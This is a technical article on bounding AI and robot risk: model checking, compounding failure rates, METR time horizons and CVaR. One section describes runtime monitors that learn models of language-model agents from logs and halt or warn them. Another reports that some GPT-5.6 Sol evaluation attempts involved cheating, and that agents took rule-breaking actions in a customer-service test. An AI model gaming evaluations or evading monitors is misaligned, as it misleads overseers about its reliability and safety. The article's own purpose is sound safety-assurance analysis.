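A bound on the 99th percentile of cost does not limit the cost of the worst 1 percent of runs. Suppose a system costs 1 in 99.1 percent of runs and 1,001 in the rest. Its expected cost is exactly 10, and it costs at most 44 in more than 99 percent of runs, so it meets both requirements. Conditional value-at-risk would reflect the high-cost runs because it averages over the worst runs.

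### Unfolding the model

Computing the probability of finishing within a budget requires state augmentation, which in this field is called unfolding. If b is the budget left and x(s, b) is the highest probability of reaching the target from state s at a cost of at most b, then

x(s, b) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, b − c(s, a)),

where the maximum covers the actions with c(s, a) ≤ b. The value is 1 in the target and 0 if the system can't afford any action. The best policy may depend on b, for example by taking a risky shortcut when little budget is left. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) notes that it needs no other information about the past.

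A model with a million states and a budget of 1,000 unfolds into about a billion pairs (s, b). But because costs are never negative, b can't rise, so a tool can work through the budgets in order, starting from 0. For the robot, x(0) = 0 and x(b) = 0.1 + 0.9 · x(b − 1), which gives 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 for the next three budgets. If the highest action cost is k, the tool needs to keep only the values for the previous k budgets. Memory use then stops growing with B, although the running time still grows. The same computation finds the quantile, which is the first b whose value reaches 0.99, here 44. The tool should first check that the probability without a budget exceeds 0.99, because otherwise the search may never end.

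With several costs, b becomes a list of remaining budgets, and there is usually no single smallest budget. A robot might need either 40 units for damage and 10 for noise, or 25 for damage and 30 for noise. Storm's developers published methods for several cost limits in 2018 and 2020. In continuous time, a designer can also use a coarse grid of budgets. *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that a small change in the budgets changes the probability by at most a fixed multiple of that change, so the grid's error has a known bound.

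Storm can also check whether one policy can meet several requirements at once, with queries such as multi(P>=0.3 [ F "one" ], P>=0.5 [ G "two" ]). If the designer leaves both thresholds open, Storm returns the curve of best possible trade-offs.

### Why a model checker can stop too early

Most tools solve these equations by *value iteration*. To compute the probability of reaching a target, they set the value to 1 in target states and 0 in all others, then apply the equations repeatedly. After k rounds, each state's value is the probability of reaching the target from that state within k steps. The tools usually stop when a round changes no value by more than a small number ε, such as 10⁻⁶.

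That rule is unreliable when events are rare. Suppose that at each step a robot causes a fire with probability 10⁻⁷, its owner retires it with the same probability, and otherwise it continues. The true probability that it eventually causes a fire is 0.5. The first round raises the value from 0 to 10⁻⁷, a change below ε, so the algorithm stops and returns 10⁻⁷. A rule based on relative change would run for about 900,000 rounds and return 0.083. The values approach the true probability from below, so the algorithm always underestimates the risk of harm.

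The problem also occurs with real tools. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small model whose correct answer is 0.75. With ε = 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248.

*Interval iteration* computes an upper bound as well as a lower one. It starts one set of values at 0 and another at 1, repeatedly applies the same equation to both, and stops when they are less than 2ε apart. The midpoint is then within ε of the true value. This method gave a correct result on Quatmann and Katoen's model after roughly 300,000 rounds, and it would take about 66 million in the fire example.

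If a robot can drive in circles forever, the method's upper bound can stay at 1 on that loop, because each state's value is calculated from another's. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes how tools avoid this by first merging each such loop into a single state. Expected costs have no obvious upper bound to start from, so a tool has to derive one from a limit on how often the system can visit each state.

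Quatmann and Katoen found a faster way to bound the probability p of eventually reaching the target. Let pₖ be the probability of reaching it within k steps and qₖ the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. In a model with one undecided state, p = pₖ + qₖ · p, so p = pₖ/(1 − qₖ). In the fire example, one round gives 10⁻⁷/(2 · 10⁻⁷) = 0.5. With many undecided states, the smallest and largest of these ratios give lower and upper bounds. On their benchmarks, the method was about 20 percent faster than interval iteration on average.

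Rounding errors can still make a correct algorithm return wrong results. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) used a proof assistant to verify interval iteration from the mathematics down to low-level code (*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*). They control the direction of rounding so that the bounds remain valid, and report speeds competitive with existing tools.

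*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) tests the tool on 96 problems from two tool competitions, with limits of 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory per problem. Two bounds per state take 16 bytes, so 12 gigabytes could hold them for at most 750 million states, and far fewer once the transitions are stored too. The billion pairs above wouldn't fit. The tests used a precision of 10⁻³ for methods with guaranteed bounds and 10⁻⁶ for the others, but the guaranteed 10⁻³ is more useful for a safety case. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a competition report, covers more advanced problems that tools were only starting to support.

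### Learning a model of an AI agent from its logs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) estimates the transition probabilities of an agent built on a large language model from the agent's behavior, because nobody can write them down in advance. A developer defines a few states and actions, and AgentGuard records each tool call as a transition. If an agent called a tool 100 times in some state and 75 calls led to the same next state, that transition gets a probability of 0.75. The model checker Storm then checks the model repeatedly while the agent works.

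Koohestani applies this to RepairAgent, which uses 14 tools to fix software bugs. AgentGuard estimates the probability of a successful fix and the expected number of cycles until completion. A very high expected number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, and the developer can have AgentGuard stop it. Completion has to include failed attempts, because otherwise PRISM's rule would make the expected number infinite for any agent that sometimes gives up. The paper is a proof of concept and does not measure the accuracy of the estimates.

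In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) remove the need to define states by hand. Their program learns a decision tree that groups situations by which tool the agent tends to call next, using questions such as "has it written a file yet?". They tested it on 1,000 ordinary logs of a simple file-handling agent and 1,000 with inserted anomalies. It detected unusual lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but raised many false alarms for the ratios. They had not yet built a planned step to refine the states automatically.

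TriCEGAR reports the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all choices of tools, so both values describe the best case. If even the lowest probability of failure is high, an alarm is justified, but a low value does not show that the agent is safe. Checking a safety limit requires the highest probability of failure, which Storm uses for a formula like P<=0.01 [ F "failure" ].

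*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first published as *Pro2Guard* (2025), reports the most detailed experiments. The system learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. For each state, PRISM computes the probability that the agent stays safe from there on. During a run, ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. One rule is that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the state has to record whether the ten minutes have passed.

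The tests used simulated household tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. ProbGuard either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

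The strictest setting prevents most unsafe runs largely by cutting most runs short, 87 percent of them if no run counts as both unsafe and completed. Among the rest, 20 percent were unsafe, compared with 41 percent without a monitor, so the model can pick out risky runs to some extent. With warnings, the unsafe share is nearly as low, at 23 percent, and far more tasks are completed.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. Some traffic rules set a deadline, such as starting within 100 control cycles of a green light. ProbGuard handles these with a small unfolding, a countdown of 103 states. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.7, the warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised a false alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came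 between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and 0.01 seconds is too short to brake.

### What a guarantee from a learned model is worth

A model checker's result is exact for the model it receives, so its accuracy for the agent depends on how closely the model matches the agent. TriCEGAR assigns zero probability to any transition that never occurred in the logs. If a state has led to no harm in 1,000 visits, the true probability of harm per visit could still be about 0.3 percent. ProbGuard's household models avoid zeros by adding one imaginary observation to every possible transition. After 30 visits to a state with four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3 percent. This is more cautious, but the number comes from the formula rather than from evidence about the agent.

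To estimate one probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 185 runs, the lowest requirement that Wang and colleagues calculate for their driving models. Some of their household models would need around 100,000. They used 30 runs per task and acknowledge that this is too few to certify anything. Even 185 runs would leave a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which is too wide to check a limit of 1 percent. A margin of 0.1 points at the same confidence would take about 1.8 million runs.

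A system that updates its estimates after every step has many chances to be wrong. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses confidence intervals designed to hold at all times simultaneously, however often someone checks them.

More data does not fix a model whose states leave out something important. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and end with probability 1/2 after each step, while the other half are hard and end with probability 1/18. The average task takes 10 steps, so with enough data a model with a single "working" state learns an ending probability of 0.1, as in the robot example. Its expected cost of 10 is correct, but it predicts that 1 percent of tasks cost more than 44, when the true share is 4 percent. Wang and colleagues name this problem as a primary threat to the validity of their results, and their statistical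 bounds don't cover it. An update to the agent or its tools can also make old logs misleading.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking security rules that rely on fallible detectors, such as a program that looks for personal data, without assuming that the detectors fail independently. If two detectors each miss 5 percent of cases, independence would imply that both miss the same case only 0.25 percent of the time. If they tend to miss the same cases, that figure could be as high as 5 percent, and the method uses such worst-case values to calculate a bound. It still needs to know each detector's error rate.

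Learned models are therefore better suited to early warnings than to proofs. An owner who can't accept a cost above 44 should track the actual cost and stop the agent at 44, which works whatever the true probabilities are. The owner then needs the model only to predict how often the limit will interrupt a task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a wrong prediction would mean four interruptions per hundred tasks instead of one.

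## How small failure probabilities add up over long deployments

A model checker can calculate the chance of failure over a whole run, but it needs a model of the system. An owner without a model may know only one number, such as the probability p that the warehouse robot causes an accident at any given step. If the steps are independent, the robot gets through one step safely with probability 1 − p and through n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

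P(at least one accident in n steps) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The *union bound* is simpler. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which here is np. The sum can overestimate this probability because it counts a run with two accidents twice. The table uses p = 0.0001, the probability of harm per step in the rare harm run.

| Steps | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | Union bound np |
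|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | no information |

### Failures that depend on each other

Suppose one robot in 10,000 has a faulty brake that causes an accident at every step, while the others never have an accident. For a randomly chosen robot, the accident probability at each step is 0.0001, but the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 steps is only 0.01 percent. Suppose instead that every robot has a part that breaks exactly once, at a random step among the first 10,000, and causes an accident. The probability per step is again 0.0001, but an accident is certain. The product formula wrongly gives 63 percent in both cases, while the union bound of 100 percent is valid.

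The *hazard* at a step is the probability of failure at that step, given the history so far and no earlier failure. If the hazard never exceeds p, the robot gets through n steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ, even if the steps aren't independent. In the example with the breaking part, the hazard rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 1 at the last, so measuring it only on new robots would miss the danger.

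An owner can also start from a target for the whole deployment. To keep the chance of any accident at or below δ, independent steps need

p ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n),

and the union bound requires p ≤ δ/n. For δ = 1 percent and n = 10,000, these limits are 1.005 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶. The assumption of independence therefore gains the owner only half a percent, which is a poor reason to rely on it. For a million steps, the limit falls to about 10⁻⁸.

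### How much testing can show

If n independent trials produce no failure, p is probably small, but it needn't be zero. With 95 percent confidence, testers can exclude every value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The values that remain satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, which gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To support p = 10⁻⁶, testers need to run the robot for about three million steps without an accident, or 300 deployments of 10,000 steps. They can also treat each deployment as one trial. After 299 deployments without an accident, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of deployments have an accident. This takes about as many steps, but only the deployments have to be independent. If one of the deployments has an accident, they need about 470 deployments in total for the same claim.

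For the most critical systems, testing long enough to demonstrate the required reliability is impractical. In the early 1990s, a common requirement for flight-critical parts of airliners was a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Testing this directly would take three billion flights without a failure. Even 1,000 test rigs running day and night would need more than 3,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that no statistical method solves this problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix, also need too much testing.

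Another idea is to run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. If two programs each failed independently with probability 10⁻⁵, both would fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't establish independence at such low probabilities. Designers of flight controls have therefore calculated the risk of physical failures separately and tried to show by other means that the design contains no errors.

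A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If someone initially considers all failure rates equally likely, then after t steps without failure, the probability of another s steps without failure is t/(t + s). A robot that has worked safely for 10,000 steps has only an even chance of another 10,000. Someone with good prior reasons to expect a low failure rate can claim higher reliability, but the claim then depends mostly on those reasons rather than on the robot's record. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest".

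### Failures per demand and per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SIL). For protective functions that have to act at most once a year, it measures failure per *demand*, which is an occasion on which the function has to act. For functions that act more often or continuously, it uses dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
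|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, and confusing them can be dangerous. If the robot's emergency brake fails once in 10,000 demands, it is at the threshold of the highest level, 10⁻⁴ per demand. But if people step in front of the robot 1,000 times a day, the brake fails every ten days on average. To stay below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, it could fail at most about once in four billion demands.

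Guidance for large aircraft limits catastrophic failures to an average of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Over a ten-hour flight, that adds up to about 10⁻⁸, ten times what the older per-flight limit allowed. A failure limit for an AI agent would likewise have to specify whether it applies per action, per task or per hour.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4. Another part of the standard, however, describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini had reached the same conclusion in 1993.

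### Bounds from barrier certificates

With a model of the system, a designer can prove a bound instead of testing for one. A *stochastic barrier certificate* is a function B that gives every state a danger score with three properties:

- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every state that counts as a failure.
- From any other state, the expected score after the next step is at most c above the present score.

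If the run starts in state s₀, the probability of a failure within n steps is at most

B(s₀) + cn.

The proof tracks the score plus c for every step still to come, and stops the run at its first failure. This sum starts at B(s₀) + cn and never rises on average. At the end it is at least 1 if the run failed and at least 0 otherwise, so the probability of failure is at most B(s₀) + cn. If the score is 0 before a failure and 1 after it, and c = p, this gives the union bound again.

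If c = 0, the bound is simply B(s₀), for unlimited time. Suppose the robot works near the open edge of a loading dock. At each step it moves one metre away from the edge with probability 0.6 and one metre towards it with probability 0.4. Let B(x) = (2/3)ˣ at a distance of x metres. The expected score then never changes, because

0.6 · (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 · (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ.

A robot that starts 20 metres from the edge therefore falls with probability at most 0.0003, however long it works.

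However, this proof requires an endless floor. If a wall stands 30 metres from the edge and the robot stays in place when it would hit the wall, the expected score rises by about 10⁻⁶ per step there. The bound on the probability of falling within n steps becomes 0.0003 + 10⁻⁶ · n, which is about 1 percent for 10,000 steps but exceeds 1 for a million, making it useless. No certificate can guarantee a low risk over unlimited time, because a robot that keeps drifting back towards the edge will eventually fall with probability 1.

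The same is true of any system that, from every state, has at least a fixed positive chance of failing within a fixed number of steps. A useful certificate with c = 0 needs a system that can settle into states where failure is impossible, or whose hazard falls fast enough. Hazards of 10⁻⁵ · 0.999ᵗ at step t add up to 0.01 over unlimited time, but the sum of hazards of 10⁻⁵/(t + 1) grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain. An AI agent that keeps receiving new tasks is unlikely to meet either condition. Even for a suitable system, a modelling error of 10⁻⁶ in the expected score turns c = 0 into c = 10⁻⁶.

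### Do the errors of language models compound?

Yann LeCun has used the product formula to argue that language models can't become reliable over long outputs. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer irreversibly away from every correct answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, this probability is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005 percent after 10,000.

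The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on errors being permanent. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.001 per step and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.1 per step. In the long run it is off track 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent, of the time, and this share doesn't grow with the length of the task. Some evidence suggests that models do recover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes the growing length of tasks that AI agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

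Recovery can help a system finish its task without undoing the harm it caused. A robot that notices a broken crate can still complete its delivery, but the crate stays broken. The compounding formulas therefore still apply to irreversible harm, with p as the probability that a step is harmful.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that compounding also magnifies improvements. If a model gets each step right with probability q and can't correct errors, it has a 50 percent chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 extends this from 69 steps to 693. To isolate execution from planning, the researchers gave models the plan and the necessary knowledge for long, simple tasks. Accuracy per step fell as the tasks went on, which is worse than the constant error rate e that LeCun assumes. It fell partly because models made more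 mistakes when their earlier ones were still in view. Letting the models reason before each answer reduced this effect, so it isn't a fixed property of language models.

### Ord's half-life and METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures their *time horizon*. An agent's 50 percent horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to have a 50 percent chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. A long deployment often consists of such separate tasks, so its owner needs the failure probability for each.

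Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for every minute a human would need. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life. The 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord found the ratio close enough, given the noise in the data. It fits later models less well:

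| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | 231 min | about 70 min |

The Opus 4.5 figures are METR's first estimates on its older set of tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from a March analysis by METR (2026), which gives the 50 percent horizon directly. The 80 percent horizon includes a correction that raised it by 9 percent, to 76 minutes.

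Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6, which would put the 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 109 minutes. This convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026 (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*).

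The horizon estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons also depends on occasional failures at very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80 percent horizon rose to over 2 hours, bringing their ratio much closer to Ord's original one.

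METR (2026) calls time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks and reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more have measured human times. In June, METR (2026) estimated a 50 percent horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust.

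Even a perfectly measured curve could make the hazard seem to fall when it is constant within every task. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of 1 hour for half of the tasks and 16 hours for the rest. The chance of failing in the first hour is 27 percent. Among attempts that survive eight hours, the chance of failing in the ninth is 4.5 percent, because nearly all of those attempts are at tasks with the 16-hour half-life.

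Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proposes using repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task, even when tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard rises during a task, the single task that matches two one-hour runs is shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, it is longer. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, that result disappears if the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times. The result also rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

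Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, as the product formula requires. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 attempts a randomly chosen task from this group ten times, all ten attempts will therefore succeed at least about a third of the time. Ten independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would all succeed only about once in a thousand times. A pilot project that repeats a few tasks can therefore show high reliability but provide little evidence about new tasks.

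None of this yields the small probabilities that a long deployment needs. For Opus 4.6, a constant hazard implies a 99 percent horizon of about 10 minutes, while Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6 implies less than 40 seconds. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on its methods. Performance outside the benchmark may also be much lower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates that the 80 percent horizon for real work inside AI companies is about 9 minutes for Google and, after Naam's upward adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. METR's chart shows 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

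### Failing a task and doing harm

A time horizon measures completed tasks, not whether the agent did harm along the way. An agent that completes nearly all its tasks may still delete a customer's files. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts safe and unsafe successes separately. In its tests of two small language models on simulated customer service, a safety layer blocked up to 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks safely. After a blocked action, they recovered in at most 21 percent of cases. The probabilities of a harmful action and a failed task can thus move in opposite directions, so an owner has to estimate each from its own data.

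An agent that fails half its tasks harmlessly and does harm in one task out of 10,000 still has a 63 percent chance of doing harm at least once in 10,000 independent tasks. What counts as a harmful failure also matters, as the test runs show over their first 10,000 steps:

| Test run | Chance of a step with any harm | Chance of a step with at least 10 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 0% |
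| Early burst | 100% | 0% |
| Late burst | 0% | 0% |
| Thinning | 100% | 0% |
| Rare harm | 63% | 63% |

A limit of 1 percent forbids even a single scratch in most deployments when the threshold is low, but when the threshold is high, it rejects only rare harm and allows the steady run to continue forever. An owner who chooses the high threshold to prevent serious accidents therefore also needs a budget for smaller harms. Neither threshold distinguishes an accident of 100 units from one of 10,000, so the size of the harm in the worst runs needs its own limit.

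## Conditional value-at-risk as a limit on the worst runs

Banks also have to limit their losses in the worst cases, because some investments usually earn a little but occasionally lose a lot. One measure they use is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst *x* percent of cases, for a stated *x*. For the warehouse robot, it could be the average total harm over the worst 5 percent of runs.

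### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let C be the total cost of a run and α the worst fraction, such as 5 percent. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) is the smallest amount that a run stays within with probability at least 1 − α:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is another name for the quantile in the section on probabilistic model checking. The example system in that section has a cost of 1 in 99.1 percent of runs and 1,001 in the rest. Its VaR for the worst 1 percent of runs is only 1, but its CVaR is 901, because nine tenths of those runs have a cost of 1,001.

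Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR is the solution of a simple minimization problem:

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }.

Raising z by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by P(C > z)/α times as much. This reduces the sum as long as C exceeds z in more than a fraction α of runs, so the minimum lies at the VaR. The minimization therefore also finds the VaR, which we don't need to know in advance. The formula also works with simulated runs if the average over them replaces the expected value.

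### Steady and rare harm over 1,000 steps

Over 1,000 steps, the steady run does exactly 10 units of harm, so its CVaR is 10 for every α. Rare harm also has an expected total of 1,000 × 0.0001 × 100 = 10, but its runs differ widely:

| Total harm | Probability | Part that belongs to the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.48% | none |
| 100 | 9.05% | 4.53 percentage points |
| 200 | 0.45% | all |
| 300 or more | 0.02% | all |

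The average over the worst 5 percent is therefore

(0.0453 · 100 + 0.0045 · 200 + 0.0002 · 300) / 0.05 ≈ 110.

The minimization formula gives the same result. The expression being minimized equals 200 at z = 0, about 110 at z = 100 and slightly over 200 at z = 200.

Only about half of the runs with a single accident count towards the worst 5 percent. Averaging over all runs at or above the VaR would give 105 instead of 110. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this complication in 1999 by assuming a loss distribution without jumps. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the theory to distributions with jumps.

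| Test run, first 1,000 steps | Expected total | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early burst | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Late burst | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinning | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Rare harm | 10 | 100 | 110 |

A CVaR limit of 50 rejects the rare-harm run, which a limit of 50 on the expected total would accept. The other four runs involve no chance, so their CVaR equals their total and the limit works like a budget over the same 1,000 steps.

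### Single steps and whole runs

A designer might prefer to apply CVaR to each step, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does for rewards in the long run. But the CVaR of single steps doesn't determine the CVaR of their total. The previous section described two other systems with an accident probability of 0.0001 per step, one with a part that breaks exactly once and one with a faulty brake in one robot out of 10,000. If each accident does 100 units of harm, the three systems compare as follows:

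| System | CVaR of each step | CVaR of the total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Part that breaks once in 10,000 steps | 0.2 | 100 |
| Rare harm (independent accidents) | 0.2 | 110 |
| Faulty brake in one robot out of 10,000 | 0.2 | 200 |

The limit therefore has to apply to the total, which makes planning harder. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows why with an example, adapted here to the warehouse. The robot gets a routine order with probability 0.5 and earns 10 euros. Otherwise it gets a fragile order. If it refuses the order, it earns nothing. If it accepts, it earns 100 euros with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. For earnings, the worst runs are those that earn least, so a higher CVaR is better.

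Suppose the owner cares about the worst 70 percent of runs. Before the order arrives, refusing fragile orders is the better plan, with a CVaR of 2.9 euros compared with −7.1 for accepting them. Once a fragile order has arrived, accepting it is better, with a CVaR of 14.3 euros compared with 0 for refusing. If the plan is to accept fragile orders, losses and routine orders fill the worst 70 percent of runs as calculated at the start, so none of the successful fragile deliveries count. After a fragile order arrives, routine orders are no longer possible, and half of the successful deliveries fall within the worst 70 percent. A plan that was optimal at the start thus stops being optimal partway through, although nothing unexpected has happened, which is called *time inconsistency*.

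*Nested* CVaR avoids the problem. It takes the CVaR of the last step's cost, adds the cost of the step before, takes the CVaR of the result, and so on back to the start. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* gives equations for planning with nested risk measures. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only nested measures are time-consistent.

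However, nested CVaR differs from the CVaR of the total cost, which researchers call *static* CVaR. Suppose a robot enters a dangerous area with probability 0.05 and, once there, causes a fire with probability 0.05. A fire costs 1,000 units. The static CVaR for the worst 5 percent is 0.0025 · 1,000 / 0.05 = 50. The nested CVaR is 1,000, because it takes the worst 5 percent of outcomes within the worst 5 percent of situations. The robot would therefore meet a limit of 100 on static CVaR but not on nested CVaR.

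### An error that lasted eight years

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues seemed to have found an efficient way to plan for static CVaR. Their method adds the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, to the state. It builds on a correct way to calculate the CVaR of a fixed policy.

In the example with the fragile orders, take the worst 50 percent of runs and let w be the share of them that begin with a fragile order. Half of all runs begin that way, so the worst half contains a fraction w of the fragile orders and a fraction 1 − w of the routine ones. The CVaR is the lowest value, over all w between 0 and 1, of

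w · (CVaR of a fragile order for its worst fraction w) + (1 − w) · 10.

If the robot always refuses, the lowest value is 0, at w = 1. If it always accepts, the lowest value is 0.4 · (−50) + 0.6 · 10 = −14, at w = 0.4. Refusing is therefore optimal, with a CVaR of 0.

The planning method instead chooses the best action separately for each w and then takes the lowest result. At w = 0.6, this gives a CVaR of 4 euros, which no policy can achieve. The robot has to either accept or refuse, and the worst half of its runs depends on which it does. At w = 0.6, both actions have the same value for a fragile order, so the method may choose either. If it chooses to accept, it gives a CVaR of 4 for a policy whose true CVaR is −14.

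Hau and colleagues published this counterexample in 2023. They prove that a finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, and they list five later papers whose claims the counterexample undermines. Researchers had also applied the method to motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar method works for VaR, where changing the order of the two choices makes no difference.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the error to inconsistent risk levels. In its example, half of all runs pass through a critical state, where the method's policy takes action 2 if the risk level is at most 0.5 and action 1 if it is higher. When the method starts at a level of 0.5, it keeps that level, so the policy takes action 2. But with action 2, the worst half of the runs consists of exactly those that pass through the critical state, which requires a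 risk level of 1 there. At that level the policy would take action 1, so no risk level is consistent with action 2.

They also prove that the method never reports a value lower than the policy's true CVaR, so for rewards, any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The error can't occur when a policy's actions don't depend on the risk level. A developer who has used the method can check its result by simulating complete runs of the policy and applying Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to the totals.

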